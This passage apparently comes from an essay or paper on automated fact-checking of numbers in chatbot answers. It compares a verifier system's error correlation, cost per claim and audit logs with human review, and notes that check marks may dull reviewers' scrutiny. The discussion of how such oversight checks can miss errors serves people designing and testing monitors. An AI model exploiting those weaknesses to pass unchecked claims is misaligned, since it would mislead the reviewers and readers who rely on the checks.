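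Critics can object that a model usually chooses the verifier's data series and writes its query, so the verifier is less independent than it looks. Suppose a chatbot uses the wrong series for 50 of 1,000 claims. A checker that errs independently 5% of the time, and picks the same wrong series in a third of those errors, will pass about one of the 50. If the same model makes the claims and checks them, it might err on half of the 50 and pick the same wrong series in 60% of those errors, in which case 15 will pass.

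Using a different model helps, but perhaps not much. People's errors may be more independent of the model's. In Shi and colleagues' study, human raters' errors correlated with the models' errors at about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. For common topics, written defaults, such as a fixed series for "inflation", would also mean that the model no longer chooses the series.

Cost is a clearer advantage. CEDAR spent 4.6 cents per claim on its main test, while a reviewer who is paid $30 an hour and spends three minutes on each claim costs $1.50 per claim. Checking all 392 claims by hand would cost $588. Running CEDAR on all of them and reviewing 132 by hand would cost about $216, of which $198 is human labour. A company that produces ten times as much text will therefore have to either pay for ten times as many reviewer hours or review a smaller share of its claims.

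A verifier can also keep a record of each check. Few readers will open it, but a single journalist or auditor can use it to rerun thousands of checks and publish the failures. This is impossible when the only evidence is a model's opinion that an answer looks right.

The most serious objection is that checking numbers covers only a small part of what people need to oversee. The verifier can still answer this objection if reviewers use the time saved on looking up figures to examine baselines, omissions and causes. But an organisation may just cut the reviewers' hours, and a page full of check marks may make reviewers less suspicious of the argument. A developer can test whether reviewers still scrutinise the argument by adding misleading answers with correct numbers to the review list and counting how many they catch.
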